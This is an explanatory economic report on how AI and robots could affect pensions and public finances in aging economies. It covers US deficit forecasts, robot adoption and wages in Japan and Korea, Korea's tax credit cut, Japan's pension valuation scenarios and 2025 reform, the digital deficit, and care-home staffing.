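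In the model, longer lives strain pay-as-you-go systems by raising the number of retirees per worker. This ratio equals the chance of surviving to retirement divided by the number of children per household who grow up to work. As people live longer, more of them reach retirement, and households save more and have fewer children. If survival rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the next generation shrinks from 1.0 to 0.9 of its parents' size, the ratio rises from 0.8 to 1.0. AI raises births a little by making households richer.

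It also raises wages, unless AI can replace labor very easily. According to Yango, wages would fall only if AI could replace labor much more easily than standard estimates imply. Those estimates may be a poor guide to AI systems that now finish whole tasks by themselves.

### Does growth outweigh everything else?

Harris and colleagues find that GDP growth has by far the largest effect on the deficit of any variable in their model, which is the optimists' best argument. Kevin Khang, head of global economic research at the asset manager Vanguard, told Reuters that US debt would reach about 120% of GDP by the late 2030s if AI lifted growth to 3% a year, the outcome he thinks most likely, and 180% if AI disappointed. There is a precedent in the 1990s, when a stock market boom helped raise federal revenue by 2.2% of GDP, mostly through taxes on capital gains, although the improvement faded within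 a decade.

The trouble is that most of the budget gain from faster growth comes from spending that does not keep up with GDP. Dynan and colleagues calculate what happens if productivity grows by an extra half a point a year for 30 years and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP ends up 16% larger, and debt reaches 136% of GDP in 2056 instead of 175%. Of that 39-point improvement, 30 points come from spending growing more slowly than GDP, 7 from the existing debt shrinking relative to the economy (after allowing for higher interest rates), and 2 from revenue growing faster than GDP.

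Part of that comes from Social Security's price indexation. Another part comes from the assumption that discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year for defense, education, transportation and other programs, will fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues doubt that voters would accept this as a continuation of current policy, and point out that nondefense discretionary spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades. If Congress kept spending in line with GDP, most of the 39 points would disappear.

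The Brookings result probably also depends mainly on spending growing more slowly than the economy. Reason estimates that an extra point of productivity growth would bring in $834 billion in tax revenue in 2036, about a fifth of the deficit it expects. If the Brookings boom is of similar size, more than half of its $2.2 trillion improvement has to come from something other than taxes.

Other forecasts of the deficit vary widely. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a model from Yale's Budget Lab in which the 2035 deficit is 3.7% of GDP with an AI boom and 6.2% without one. In a model in the Washington Examiner, faster productivity growth makes the deficit larger, at 7.9% of GDP instead of 7.2%, because richer people buy more health care and interest rates rise. That result is hard to reconcile with the others, though people have historically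 bought more health care as they got richer.

Growth would do less for the rich world as a whole. The OECD expects debt in its member countries to rise from 110% of output to about 150% in 2036. Filiz Unsal, its deputy director of economic policy and research, told Reuters that an AI boom would lower the 2036 figure by 10 points if it raised employment. She also said that wages were more likely to rise if employment did not. For a pension system, that means more contributors or better-paid ones, but perhaps not both. OECD research also suggests that AI could raise productivity in Britain about as much as in the United States, but only half as much in Italy and Japan, where companies adopt it more slowly and the industries that could benefit are smaller.

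## Factories in Japan and Korea: what decades of robots did for the tax base

The European and American results come from models, but Japan and Korea provide historical evidence because their factories have been installing robots for decades while their populations aged. Those robots weld, paint and assemble, so their effects are only a partial guide to what AI that does office work would do.

### How many robots, and how many retirees

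In 2025 Korea had 1,066 industrial robots in operation for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every nine, the highest ratio in the world. Japan had 452, or about one for every 22, and the world average was 152. These figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, as reported in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* and Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026).

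Korea's figure for 2024 was higher, at 1,220, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*. The fall of an eighth in one year probably reflects a change in the data, since the number of robots in factories worldwide grew by 9% to 5 million in 2025, according to the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Korea leads by a wide margin on either figure.

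Robot density does not follow the old-age dependency ratio. Korea has more than twice as many robots per factory worker as Japan, although its ratio is only 29 and Japan's is 55.

### Why aging leads companies to buy robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, trace robot adoption to a shortage of one kind of worker. Production work takes strength and dexterity, and people do less of it as they get older. In the model, everyone up to 55 does production work and everyone older does support work, which simplifies a gradual change. When a country ages, production workers become scarce and their wages rise. A company then gives a task to a machine if

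wage ÷ (worker's output as a multiple of the machine's) > cost of renting the machine

If a robot costs $40,000 a year and does exactly as much work as one welder, a company will rent the robot if it has to pay welders $45,000, but not if it pays them $38,000. A shortage of workers also makes it more profitable to invent new robots, which expands the range of tasks that machines can do.

To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the number of robots that 60 countries added per 1,000 industrial workers between 1993 and 2014 with how much each country aged. They measured aging as the rise, from 1990 to 2025, in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. They included the years after 2014 because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a company that buys one has to think about its future workforce.

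A rise of 10 percentage points in that ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers, while the average country added about 3. Aging alone accounted for about 35% of the variation between countries in robots added. The ratio was expected to rise by 51 points in Germany and 28 in the United States, and that difference explains about half of Germany's lead in adding robots.

The causation could run the other way if well-paid, automated industries attracted young migrants and kept a country younger. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's aging from its birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which were not a response to robots. The estimated effect of aging on robot adoption was slightly larger with this method. Aging before 1990 did not predict robot adoption after 1993, which also supports the view that aging drives adoption.

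The test excludes Japan because its robot statistics included some specialized machinery until 2000, so the numbers are not comparable over time. Korea is included, and it aged fastest and added the most robots of any country in the sample. The link between aging and robot adoption weakens in some of the checks that reduce the influence of Korea and other outliers, but it remains significant.

The paper also found that the number of older people does not affect robot adoption separately from the age mix of the workforce. Companies buy robots when they are short of production workers, and a growing number of pensioners gives them no further reason to buy them. These robots therefore go to factories, even if a country's worst shortage is in care homes.

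In the industries most open to automation, aging raised output per worker and lowered the labor share. The same combination widens the deficit in Bastani and colleagues' simulation. Aging did not increase the use of computers or manual machine tools, which help workers without replacing them.

### AI may replace younger workers

AI affects a different part of the workforce than robots do. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies* (André and Schief, 2026), an OECD paper, uses an international survey of adult skills to estimate how exposed workers of different ages are to AI. Exposure to either automation or augmentation is highest in mid-career. Exposure to automation alone is higher among younger workers and falls quickly with age, because AI tends to complement experience.

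An older workforce therefore has fewer people whose tasks AI could take over. That should limit both the number of displaced workers and the fall in the labor share, but it also limits how much labor AI can save, which is what an aging country wants from it. AI could still hurt pensions if it removes many entry-level jobs, since the youngest workers have the most years of contributions ahead of them.

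Older workers are still at risk despite their lower exposure. The 2025 study *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* finds, using standard labor market indicators, that they recover less well from losing a job and are less likely to move to another sector or occupation. André and Schief expect AI to require a lot of retraining and job changes, and warn that older societies may be worse at both.

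### Japan: more robots and more factory jobs

Robots seem to have increased factory employment in Japan. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) studied the years 1978 to 2017 using the Japan Robot Association's records of robot shipments and prices. Welding robots, which carmakers use heavily, became much cheaper, while the assembly robots used in electronics fell less in price, so the economists could compare industries that faced large price cuts with industries that faced small ones.

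When robot prices fell by 1%, an industry used 1.54% more robots and employed 0.44% more people. Robots took over tasks, but they also cut costs and prices, which raised sales so much that manufacturers needed more workers. The result held when Adachi and colleagues left out cars and electrical machinery, the two industries whose demand was most likely to affect robot prices.

They also compared local labor markets and found that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2% in Japan. An earlier American study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which had a similar design, found a fall of 1.6%. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, members of the team call Japan's experience peculiar because its factories adopted robots very early and bought them from domestic makers.

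The effect on the tax base depends on whether these were additional workers or people who moved from elsewhere. Comparisons between industries and regions cannot show which, because one region can gain workers at another's expense. The extra jobs were almost all in manufacturing, and the study found no clear effect on the number of non-working people who depended on a relative's income. An earlier study by some of the same researchers (Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues, 2019) used different robot data and found more manufacturing jobs in regions with more robots, but no clear link with total employment. So robots probably helped Japan keep its factories staffed and competitive, but there is little evidence that they increased the number of people paying contributions.

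### Korea: fewer openings and slower wage growth

The Korean evidence is less favorable. *The impact of robots on labor demand* used job advertisements to study Korean cities. It estimated each city's exposure to robots from the city's initial mix of industries and the number of robots those industries later bought nationwide. Robots did not reduce overall demand for labor. But one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with vacancy growth 2.6 percentage points lower in manufacturing and 2.5 points lower in routine jobs. Vacancy growth in services did not change significantly.

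The main estimate in *Industrial Robots Act as a Constraint on Real Wage Growth*, Jang's Bank of Korea study of 2010 to 2018, is that a one-unit increase in an industry's use of robots raised the number of workers by about 0.1 percentage points and lowered real wage growth by about 0.3 points. Pension contribution revenue from the industry would therefore grow about 0.2 points more slowly, even though the industry employed more people.

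Large companies seem to replace more workers than small ones. Asia Economy's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* describes research by Jeong Sora, a doctoral candidate at the University of Seoul. Among companies with 300 or more employees, those that introduced robots had 4.2% lower employment growth on average than those that did not. Companies that adopted AI had faster employment growth than companies as a whole but slower real wage growth. Companies choose whether to adopt robots or AI, so some of these differences may have existed beforehand.

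AI and robots also affect different groups of Korean workers. *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies* finds that AI, big data and internet-connected devices reduced employment mainly among highly skilled workers and women, especially in services outside the IT industry. Robots had mostly affected less skilled men in factories. Better-paid workers pay more in income tax and contributions, so the government would lose more revenue for each of them who lost a job.

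Several things could explain why the two countries differ. The Japanese study starts in 1978, when robots were new and Japanese manufacturers were gaining customers abroad, while most of the Korean evidence comes from factories that already had many robots. The Korean studies also measure vacancies and wages, which can weaken before employment does. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, wages do not fall when a country develops robots in response to its own aging, but they can fall when robots spread because of advances made elsewhere. That fits Japan, which makes its own robots, though Korea also makes many of the robots it uses.

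The Japanese mechanism may not carry over to services, because a carmaker with lower costs can sell more cars around the world, while a café can sell only to people nearby. Korea had an estimated 9,000 unstaffed shops by the end of 2024, according to the South China Morning Post's *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026). Owners blame rising wages and a shortage of suitable staff, and the head of a chain that uses a robot arm to make coffee points to the falling number of baristas in their early twenties. Here too a shortage of younger workers leads to automation, but lower costs are unlikely to create many new jobs.

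### Public finances over the same decades

The table compares the two economies since 1990. The figures are approximate.

| | Japan | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour worked, yearly average since 1990 | a little over 1% | about 4%, much slower recently |
| Labor share, counting part of self-employed income as wages | fell | fell |
| Social contributions, % of GDP, 1990 | 7.5 | 2 |
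| Same, early 2020s | 13 | 8 |
| Gross public debt, % of GDP, 1990 | 65 | 13 |
| Same, 2024 | 235 | 50 |

Social contributions rose sharply in both countries, but robots are an unlikely cause. Contributions as a share of GDP equal the average contribution rate multiplied by covered wages as a share of GDP. In Japan, contributions rose by about 70% relative to GDP while the labor share fell, so nearly all of the increase must have come from higher rates and wider coverage. Japan raised its main pension contribution rate every year from 2004 to 2017. Korea started from almost nothing because its National Pension was only two years old in 1990, and it added employment insurance in 1995 and long-term care insurance in 2008.

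The trend in Korea's labor share also depends on how the earnings of the self-employed are counted. Employees' pay has risen as a share of national income because many people left family businesses and small shops for paid jobs. The labor share falls only if part of what the self-employed used to earn is counted as wages. The move into paid jobs still helped the pension system, since contributions are easier to collect from employees than from shopkeepers.

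The large difference in debt shown in the table is weak evidence about the effect of robots. Japan's debt grew after its property and stock market bubble burst around 1990, through years of weak growth, falling prices and government stimulus, while spending on older people kept rising. Korea's economy was still catching up with richer countries, and it had few retirees with full pensions. Korea's greater number of robots is only one of many differences between the two countries.

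The comparison between Japan and Korea cannot show how robots affected government budgets, because it covers only two countries and neither can be observed without robots. Japan might have borrowed even more without them. The comparison does show that heavy factory automation is not enough to keep an aging country's finances healthy, since Japan had some of the most automated factories in the world while its debt more than tripled.

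One reason is that manufacturing produces only about a fifth of Japan's GDP and a little over a quarter of Korea's. If robots raised factory output by 20% and nothing else changed, GDP would grow by about 4% in Japan and 5% in Korea. But the working-age population of each country is projected to fall by more than 30% over four decades. AI could reach much more of the economy than robots did, which is the best reason to expect a larger effect this time.

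### Korea's "robot tax"

In 2017 the government of South Korean President Moon Jae-in cut a tax credit for companies that invested in equipment to raise productivity, including automation equipment. Starting in 2018, large companies could deduct 1% of the investment from their tax bill instead of 3%, and mid-sized companies 3% instead of 5%. Small companies kept their 7% credit. The cut made automation slightly more expensive for larger companies. It reduced a subsidy for buying robots and did not tax them, though newspapers called it the world's first robot tax.

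The smaller credit raised little money per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the cost of an industrial robot at $50,000 to $120,000. For a $100,000 robot, a 2-point cut in the credit raises $2,000 once, or about $167 a year over the robot's 12-year life. If the robot replaced a worker who earned $35,000, the pension system would lose 9% of that wage, or $3,150, every year. The smaller credit would make up about a twentieth of the loss. The company's higher profits would also bring in some corporate tax, but that goes to the general budget.

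The effect on companies was probably small too. The Japanese estimates suggest that a 2% rise in robot prices would reduce the number of robots in use by about 3% and employment in the affected industries by almost 1%, since cheaper robots had created jobs there. Both figures are probably too high for a tax change. Adachi and colleagues treat falling prices partly as a sign that robots were becoming able to do new tasks, and a smaller tax credit does not change what robots can do.

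The effect of the cut is hard to isolate in Korean data. The minimum wage rose by 16.4% in January 2018, just as the smaller credit took effect, and gave companies a much stronger reason to automate. When investment weakened, the government raised the credit in 2020 to 2% for large companies, 5% for mid-sized ones and 10% for small ones, and in 2021 it folded the scheme into a general investment credit. Robot density grew by an average of 7% a year between 2019 and 2024, so the cut had no obvious effect. But the episode shows how quickly a government worried about growth can abandon a measure that discourages investment, which is a problem for any plan to tax AI use directly.

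### How much of a shrinking workforce AI could offset

*From Labor Scarcity to AI Society* (Draudt-Véjares and Zhuang, 2026) describes how East Asian governments see AI mainly as a way to cope with scarce labor. In 2025, the Bank of Korea estimated that without AI, the shrinking workforce would make Korea's GDP 16.5% smaller in 2050 than in 2023. It estimated that AI could limit the fall to 5.9%, offsetting almost two-thirds of the loss.

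That result uses the top of the bank's range, which estimates that AI could raise GDP by 4.2% to 12.6%. If the economy has shrunk to 83.5% of its 2023 size, a 12.6% gain brings it back to about 94%, which matches the headline figure. A 4.2% gain brings it back to only 87%, offsetting about a fifth of the loss.

The high figure assumes that AI makes many workers more productive as well as replacing some, and that the benefits spread through the economy. The bank judged that about half of Korean jobs were highly exposed to AI. Roughly half of those would gain from working with it, and the others faced a greater risk of replacement or lower pay. These judgments date from early 2025 or before, so they may understate what AI can do by 2050.

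The bank expected AI to raise productivity itself by only 1.1% to 3.2%, much less than the rise it expected in GDP. Because AI does not add workers, most of the remaining growth has to come from extra investment, so contributions charged on wages would probably grow by less than GDP.

Even in the optimistic case, Korea would have a slightly smaller economy and many more older people. The dependency ratio is due to rise from 29 to 85 by 2054 while the working-age population shrinks by roughly 30%, so the number of people over 65 will about double. If Korea spent the same share of GDP on older people as it does now, each would receive about half as much.

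## Japan's public pension: how much faster growth would help

Japan's government projects the finances of its public pension system about a century ahead at least once every five years. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Outline of 2024 Actuarial Valuation, Reform Options, and Pension Distribution Projections* gives the latest results for four rates of productivity growth, so it is a useful test of what AI could do for pensions in an aging country. Faster growth helps, but new pensions fall relative to wages in all four cases.

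### Two tiers and a fixed contribution

Everyone of working age in Japan belongs to the National Pension, the first tier, which pays a flat basic pension. The full amount was about ¥69,000 a month in fiscal 2025. Company employees and civil servants also belong to Employees' Pension Insurance, the second tier, which adds a pension that rises with earnings. They and their employers together contribute 18.3% of pay to cover both tiers. The self-employed and most others outside the employees' scheme pay a flat contribution of about ¥17,000 a month, and employees' dependent spouses pay nothing.

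Before 2004, the ministry calculated at each valuation how much it would have to charge to pay the promised pensions, and the amount kept rising. A reform that year instead capped the employees' contribution at 18.3% and let pensions adjust to the money available. General taxes, including part of the consumption tax, pay half of the basic pension. In the long run, contributions supply about 70% of the money, taxes 20% and reserves 10%, according to the ministry's English-language slides.

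The reserves stood at ¥291 trillion in March 2024, or about five years of pension payments. The ministry plans to use them gradually, so that one year's worth is left in 2120. Each tier has its own fund, and the National Pension's holds only about ¥14 trillion.

### The macroeconomic slide

Normally, new pensions rise with wages and pensions already in payment rise with prices. The macroeconomic slide, which the ministry calls "modified indexation" in English, makes both rise more slowly. Each year the government subtracts a slide rate from the increase:

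slide rate = yearly fall in the number of members + 0.3%

The 0.3% accounts for people living longer. The slide rate was 0.4% in 2025 because more women and older people were working, but the ministry expects it to reach 1.3% by 2040 and 1.5% by 2050. If wages rose 2.5% in a year with a slide rate of 1.3%, new pensions would rise 1.2%. The slide ends once the ministry projects that the money will last about 100 years.

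Wages affect retirees too, because their pensions follow wages when wages grow more slowly than prices. In fiscal 2025, pensions rose 1.9% while prices rose 2.7%, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Raise Public Pension Benefits by 1.9 Pct in FY 2025* (2025). Half of that 0.8-point gap came from the slide and half from weak wage growth.

The slide cannot reduce the yen amount of a pension from one year to the next. If wages and prices barely rise, the government can apply little of the reduction and carries the rest forward to later years. Prices in Japan were flat for so long that the slide took effect in only six years between 2004 and 2025, the ministry reports. Each delay keeps current pensions higher and uses up money meant for later retirees. Faster growth therefore helps partly by allowing the slide to take effect.

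### Four growth cases

The ministry measures pensions by the replacement rate, which is a model couple's starting pension as a share of the average male employee's take-home pay. The husband earned the average wage for 40 years and the wife was his dependent. In fiscal 2024, the couple's pension started at ¥226,000 a month, a replacement rate of 61.2%. If the ministry expects the rate to fall below 50% before the next valuation, the law requires the government to review both pensions and contributions.

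The table shows the long-term assumptions, which apply from 2034. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra workers and capital do not explain. The case names are shortened.

| Case | Productivity growth, % a year | Real wage growth, % a year | Investment return above wage growth, points | Final replacement rate for the model couple, % | Year the slide ends |
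|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 56.9 | 2039 |
| Growth | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 57.6 | 2037 |
| Past trend | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 50.4 | 2057 |
| Zero growth per person | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 33–37 | none, reserve runs out in 2059 |

All four productivity growth rates come from Japan's record. The high-growth case uses the average for 1980 to 1999, and the growth case uses the average for 1980 to 2020. Japan matched or exceeded the past-trend rate about 80% of the time over the last 30 years, and the lowest rate is its worst result in that period.

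A pension can buy more even as its replacement rate falls. In the growth case, the model couple's starting pension in 2037 would be worth ¥240,000 in 2024 prices, 6% more than today's pension. In the past-trend case, the starting pension in 2057 would be worth ¥211,000 in 2024 prices, 7% less than today's.

The high-growth case ends with a lower replacement rate than the growth case. Once the slide ends, faster wage growth raises both contributions and new pensions. The reserve helps more when its investment returns exceed wage growth by a wider margin, and that margin is smaller in the high-growth case.

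The pension system saves money on existing pensions when wages grow faster than prices, but the ministry limits the saving by raising an older pension with wages again once it falls 20% behind new ones. In the ministry's *令和６(2024）年財政検証関連資料①* (2024), a set of slides that accompanies the valuation, a couple who retire in 2039 in the growth case would start with a pension worth 57.6% of wages at the time. That share would fall to 46.1% by the age of 80 and stay there. The slides put total pension spending in 2060 at 9.7% of GDP in the growth case and 10.4% in the past-trend case, compared with 9.1% in 2024.

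In the zero-growth case, real wages rise 0.1% a year and prices 0.4%, so the slide can hardly work. By 2059 the government would have postponed cuts worth 21.7%. The replacement rate would still be 50.1%, but the National Pension's fund would be empty. The basic pension would then depend entirely on each year's contributions and taxes, and the total replacement rate would drop to between 33% and 37%. Letting the slide reduce pensions in yen would avoid this drop, and the rate would settle at 45.3% in 2063. Low productivity causes the shortage, but delaying the cuts makes the eventual fall much worse.

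### Productivity, employment and investment returns

The ministry's *公的年金制度に係る令和６(2024)年財政検証のピアレビューについて* (2025), a peer review of the valuation by an advisory panel, shows how the final replacement rate responds when one assumption changes at a time:

| Change | Effect in the growth case (57.6%), points | Effect in the past-trend case (50.4%), points |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages grow 0.5 points a year faster | +0.6 | +2.4 |
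| Investment return above wage growth is 0.5 points higher | +1.9 | +2.6 |
| Initial reserve is 10% larger | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| Employees' scheme has 1% more members, who leave the flat-rate group | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Prices rise 0.5 points a year faster | 0.0 | +1.1 |

These results also explain the odd ranking of the two best cases. Wages grow 0.5 points faster in the high-growth case than in the growth case, which adds 0.6 points, but the return margin is 0.3 points smaller, which subtracts about 1.2. The net loss of 0.6 points is close to the actual difference of 0.7.

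The replacement rate ends 7.2 points higher in the growth case than in the past-trend case, and just under half of that gain comes from productivity. Wages grow 1 point a year faster, and the first half-point adds 2.4 points to the replacement rate. The second adds about 1.0, since the peer review found that slowing wage growth by half a point in the growth case lowers the rate by that much. Most of the remaining 3.8 points comes from employment, because the ministry assumes the employees' scheme will have 47.1 million members in 2040 in the growth case and 44.6 million in the past-trend case. Higher inflation also helps a little by letting the slide work. Long-run investment returns contribute almost nothing, because both cases assume the same margin over wage growth. The split is approximate, since the effects overlap.

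Employment and investment returns have recently mattered more than productivity growth. The 2024 valuation's past-trend case ended with a replacement rate of 50.4%, up from 44.5% in a 2019 case with similar economic growth. Faster productivity growth did not contribute to this improvement. By 2024, the employees' scheme had 2.6 million more members and the reserves were ¥70 trillion larger than the ministry had expected.

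Suzuki, in *Evaluation of the 2024 Actuarial Valuation*, argues that better employment and investment results explain only about 60% of the improvement since 2019. He attributes the rest to optimistic assumptions, mainly the 1.7-point margin between returns and wage growth and a large rise in immigration. He also doubts that the fertility rate, which was 1.15 children per woman in 2024, will recover to the 1.36 that the ministry assumes in the long run. Faster growth would make the system less vulnerable to low fertility. If the fertility rate settled at 1.13, the replacement rate would end at 46.8% in the past-trend case, below the legal threshold, but would still reach 56.4% in the growth case.

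Longer careers could help even more. The model husband stops contributing at 60 and draws his pension at 65. According to the ministry's slides, someone who was 20 in 2024 could get today's 61.2% replacement rate even in the past-trend case by working until 66 years and 10 months and starting the pension then.

### How much of the gap AI could close

In the OECD paper *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate that over ten years AI will add 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth in countries such as Japan and Italy, and 0.4 to 1.3 points in the United States and Britain. They combine measured gains on individual tasks with estimates of how much work AI affects and how quickly companies will adopt it.

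The ministry assumes that real wages grow as fast as labor productivity. On that assumption, AI would close between a fifth and four-fifths of the 1-point gap in wage growth between the past-trend and growth cases. Based on the peer review's results, that would raise the final replacement rate in the past-trend case from 50.4% to roughly 51–54%, if the extra growth lasted until 2120. A ten-year boom would add much less.

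A comparison using total factor productivity is less favorable. Filippucci and colleagues' *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025) puts the gain from AI at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year in the United States and up to 50% less in other G7 countries. If Japan's gain is 50% less, it would be about 0.15 to 0.35 points, while the growth case needs 0.6 points more than the past trend.

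These estimates rest mostly on older AI tools and may be too low, but a much larger boom would raise the purchasing power of pensions far more than the replacement rate. If real wages grew 2% a year for 30 years, they would be 81% higher. A starting pension of 56.9% of wages would then buy nearly 70% more than today's, although it would be a smaller share of wages.

All of this depends on workers receiving their share of the gains. In 2024, pay covered by the employees' scheme was ¥230 trillion, or 37.4% of GDP, and contributions were ¥42 trillion. If AI raised GDP by 10%, contributions would grow by ¥4.2 trillion a year if covered pay rose in proportion, but by only ¥2.1 trillion if it rose half as much. The peer review panel concluded that better pensions would require lasting increases in both productivity and the labor share, but automation tends to lower the labor share as it raises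 productivity.

The reserve offers some protection if profits grow faster than wages. Suppose real wages in the growth case grew 0.5 points more slowly while investment returns stayed the same. Slower wage growth would lower the replacement rate by 1.0 point, but the wider margin between returns and wages would raise it by 1.9. The rate would rise by about 0.9 points overall, even though workers and most retirees would be poorer than in the original case. The replacement rate is a poor guide to living standards when wages lag behind profits.

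### What the 2025 reform changed

Japan's parliament enacted a pension reform on June 13, 2025 (Lockton, *Japan plans to significantly increase defined contribution pension plan contribution limits*). It brings more part-time workers into the employees' scheme. Under the old rules, part-timers had to earn at least ¥88,000 a month, work at least 20 hours a week and work for an employer with more than 50 employees. The reform abolishes the wage requirement and phases out the company-size requirement between October 2027 and October 2035, according to the ministry's outline of the law. From October 2029 it also covers more types of unincorporated business with five or more employees, but businesses that exist by then stay exempt for now.

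Moving people into the employees' scheme helps the basic pension because the National Pension keeps its fund when they leave, so the same money supports fewer members. The ministry estimated that a similar package, covering 2 million more people, would raise the final replacement rate by 1.7 points in the growth case and 1.4 in the past-trend case. The enacted version will probably raise it slightly less because of its exemptions and slow timetable. Even so, in the growth case it could add more than the 0.6 points gained from an extra half-point of wage growth every year for a century.

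The second change concerns the basic pension, which is due to take almost all of the cuts. In the past-trend case, the slide on the earnings-related pension ends in 2026, but the slide on the basic pension continues until 2057. The model couple's basic pension falls from 36.2% of take-home pay to 25.5%, a drop of about 30%. Low earners and the self-employed lose most, because the basic pension is most or all of what they receive.

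While the bill was in parliament, the ruling parties and the main opposition party added a provision to protect the basic pension, The Japan Times reported. If the next valuation still shows the basic pension falling much further than the earnings-related one, the government must take legal steps to end both declines at the same time. The ministry estimates that this would raise the final replacement rate in the past-trend case from 50.4% to 56.2%, nearly the rate in the growth case, without any extra productivity.

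Over about a century, ¥65 trillion of the money, in today's terms, would come from the earnings-related pension, and taxpayers would contribute another ¥70 trillion because taxes pay half of the basic pension. In the growth case, nobody's lifetime pension would shrink, according to figures published by Rengo, Japan's main trade union confederation. In the past-trend case, some people who are already old would lose a little. A man born in 1949 with the model pension would lose about 0.3% of his lifetime total and a woman 0.6%, though the law calls for measures to soften such losses.

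Raising contributions instead looks unlikely. In 2026 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, agreed to try to keep social insurance premiums from rising above 17.8% of income, according to Jiji Press' *LDP, JIP Agree on Social Security Reform Outline*. The parties also want fewer dependent spouses to earn a basic pension without paying premiums.

### Would the income from AI stay in Japan?

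The valuation treats Japan's economic growth as income for people in Japan, but much of the AI that Japanese companies use comes from abroad. The digital deficit measures how much more Japan pays foreigners for digital services than it receives from them. It covers royalties and license fees for software and content; computer and information services, such as cloud computing; and professional services, including online advertising. Fees for foreign AI models are spread across these categories and are not reported separately.

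Japan's digital deficit grew from ¥2.1 trillion in 2014 to ¥5.5 trillion in 2023, according to *Rejuvenating Its Tech Industry Is Japan's Best Bet*. The Japan Times (2025) reported a record ¥6.65 trillion for 2024. Official estimates for 2025 put payments at more than ¥10 trillion and receipts at more than ¥4 trillion, leaving a deficit above ¥6 trillion, or about 1% of GDP, according to *Japan's Digital Deficit Raises Sovereignty Concerns*. Japan's total deficit in goods and services was only ¥2.5 trillion in fiscal 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Balance of Payments for 2025 F.Y. (Preliminary)* (2026), so without the digital deficit Japan would probably have had a surplus.

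Part of the increase comes from the weak yen. A white paper by METI, the economy and trade ministry, finds that imports of telecommunications, computer and information services have been flat in dollars since 2021 but have risen in yen. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also cites growing use of digital services and Japanese companies' weak position in the global digital market.

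A deficit does not mean Japan loses by buying these services. For *Gains from Digital Services Imports in Japan*, the Washington think tank CSIS surveyed Japanese exporters, who considered imported digital services critical to their competitiveness. CSIS warns that barriers to these imports would raise exporters' costs and could widen the trade deficit. A company that pays ¥1 million for AI usually expects to gain more than that, and any gain above the price goes to the company, its workers or its customers.

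Japan also earns far more from its investments abroad than it loses through the digital deficit. Its current account surplus, which includes investment income, reached a record ¥32.2 trillion in 2025 (Akimoto 2026, *Challenges Lurking Behind the Record-High Current Account Surplus*). The pension reserve receives some of this income because it holds about half its money in foreign stocks and bonds. But most of the income goes to companies and other investors, and none of it pays pension contributions. Companies also pay no Japanese corporate tax on 95% of the dividends they receive from most of their foreign subsidiaries.

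Japan can tax only part of the income from foreign AI. It can tax the profits of Japanese companies that use AI, the wages of their staff, and the profits that foreign providers record in Japan. It can generally tax a foreign provider's other business profits only if the provider has a permanent base in the country, and its tax treaty with the United States rules out withholding tax on royalties. Consumption tax applies to digital services that households buy from abroad, but businesses can usually reclaim the tax.

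The lost revenue is still small. If 30% of the ¥10 trillion in payments were profit, and Japan could tax all of that profit at about 30%, it would raise ¥0.9 trillion, less than 2% of the ¥56 trillion it pays in public pensions each year. The loss would be much larger if foreigners owned all the new machines, as in the extreme case of the European simulation.

For the pension system, the effect on wages matters more than the tax on foreign profits. Suppose a company replaces an employee who earns ¥5 million a year with a foreign AI service that costs ¥3 million. If the employee does not find another job, the pension system loses ¥915,000 a year in contributions, though it will owe that person a smaller pension later. The company saves about ¥2.5 million, including its share of the contributions, and pays roughly ¥740,000 more in corporate tax. That tax goes to the general budget and is less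 than the contributions the pension system loses.

But if the company could not have filled the job, the AI service costs the pension system nothing, and the extra profit still brings in corporate tax. Japan has many such jobs. In December 2024 there were 1.25 openings for every applicant and unemployment was 2.5%, so a displaced worker also had a good chance of finding other work. The ministry expects the pension system's membership to fall from 67.4 million in 2024 to 59.4 million in 2040, even if many more women and older people take jobs. AI labor is most likely to help Japan's pensions if it does the jobs those missing workers would have done.

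## Japan's care homes: whether robots and sensors reduce the need for staff

A government can pay pensions out of any income it can tax, but care also requires someone to provide it. Japan has subsidized robots for care homes since 2015 and measured how much staff time new technology saves. In a 2024 government trial, ten homes ended up with about 8% fewer staff per resident. If every care home in Japan achieved a similar reduction, the country would still have to find roughly four-fifths of the extra care workers it expects to need by 2040.

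### How the insurance pays care homes

Everyone in Japan aged 40 and over belongs to long-term care insurance, which began in 2000. Care will cost ¥14.6 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to the health ministry's slides on recent trends in the sector, *介護分野の最近の動向* (2026). Users pay ¥1.1 trillion of that, usually 10% of their own bill. Taxes and premiums each cover half of the rest. People over 65 pay an average premium of ¥6,225 a month, more than twice the amount in 2000. The government normally deducts the premium from their pensions, so rising care costs leave retirees with less to spend.

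The insurance pays a care home a fixed fee per resident per day, which rises with how much help the resident needs, rated from 1 to 5. A 2025 guide from the cities of Yamanashi, Koshu and Fuefuki lists daily rates of 682 units at level 1 to 971 at level 5 for small nursing homes with private rooms. A unit is worth ¥10, or slightly more in big cities. The fee does not depend on how many hours of staff time a resident receives, as long as the home has at least one full-time-equivalent care worker or nurse for every three residents.

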